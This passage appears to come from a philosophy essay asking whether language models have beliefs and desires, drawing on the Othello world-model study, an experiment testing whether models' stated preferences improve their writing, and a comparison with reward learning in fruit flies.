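Much of the recent evidence concerns beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that saw only lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, so learning to predict moves had led it to represent the board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models are stably disposed to act in pursuit of goals. They contrast their approach with Herman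 Cappelen and Josh Dever's, which argues that the models have beliefs and desires directly from their ability to answer questions and make suggestions.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough for attributed beliefs to predict what they do, which wasn't always true of early models. An interpretationist would take this as good evidence of belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why desire is harder to attribute. We can safely assume that an animal wants to eat and to escape danger, and use this to work out what it believes. With a language model we may know neither what it wants nor what it believes, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires.

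*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models' stated preferences motivate them. Seven models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, consistently enough for the outcomes to be ranked. The researchers then told each model that a certain outcome would follow if it did well at a writing task, such as a persuasive essay or a translation. A panel of three other language models judged the writing.

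The prospect of outcomes the models preferred didn't improve their writing. Prompts with these outcomes produced better text than a baseline prompt 48.6% of the time, no different from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. The models could have done better, because telling them to try harder improved their writing. They also seem to have processed the outcomes, since harmful ones made their writing worse.

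This is good evidence that a language model's choices between imaginary outcomes don't establish that it has desires. It is weaker evidence that the models have no desires. They may have doubted that an essay could save anyone, and a desire can affect which task an agent chooses without affecting how well it writes. The result also doesn't show what happens in long tasks, where a model has to choose its own steps and could give up.

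*Desire homuncularism* quotes the philosopher Keith Frankish, who calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a great deal and want nothing. That may be too strong for a model that keeps working at a problem for hours, but we can't tell from its persistence whether it has a goal of its own or is only following the user's instruction.

### What the fly is useful for

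Artificial learners and flies often resemble each other for reasons unrelated to desire. The fly experiments help distinguish between different things called "reward". A signal can drive learning without representing anything good, and an agent that stops when it has had enough needn't know what it was working for. Anyone who wants to show that a program has desires has to rule out these explanations of its behavior.

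Reward plays a different role in a language model than in a fly. The fly's reward system is in its brain, and sugar keeps the fly alive. The language model's reward came from a developer's scoring program during training, and the model loses nothing if an answer is bad. Training also changed connections throughout the network, so the model may have no separate part, like the mushroom body, where we could look for its values.

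The evidence for desire also differs between flies and language models. Language models, unlike flies, can produce statements about what they want, but these have to be discounted. A model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who have desires, so it would probably produce the sentence "I want to help" whether or not it wanted anything. However, it can respond to a change of plan described only in text, and no one has shown a comparable ability in flies.

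The fly therefore has a stronger claim to desire than the deployed language model on the reward-based theory, but a weaker one on the belief-involving theory. *Desire in AI*, a forthcoming chapter by Butlin, suggests in its PhilPeople abstract that cases from AI can help us evaluate proposed conditions for desire, and this comparison is one way they might. A useful case would be a model that contained its own reward function, kept learning from it during use, and planned with what it had learned. If we still hesitated to say that it wanted anything, we would have reason to think that both theories leave something out.
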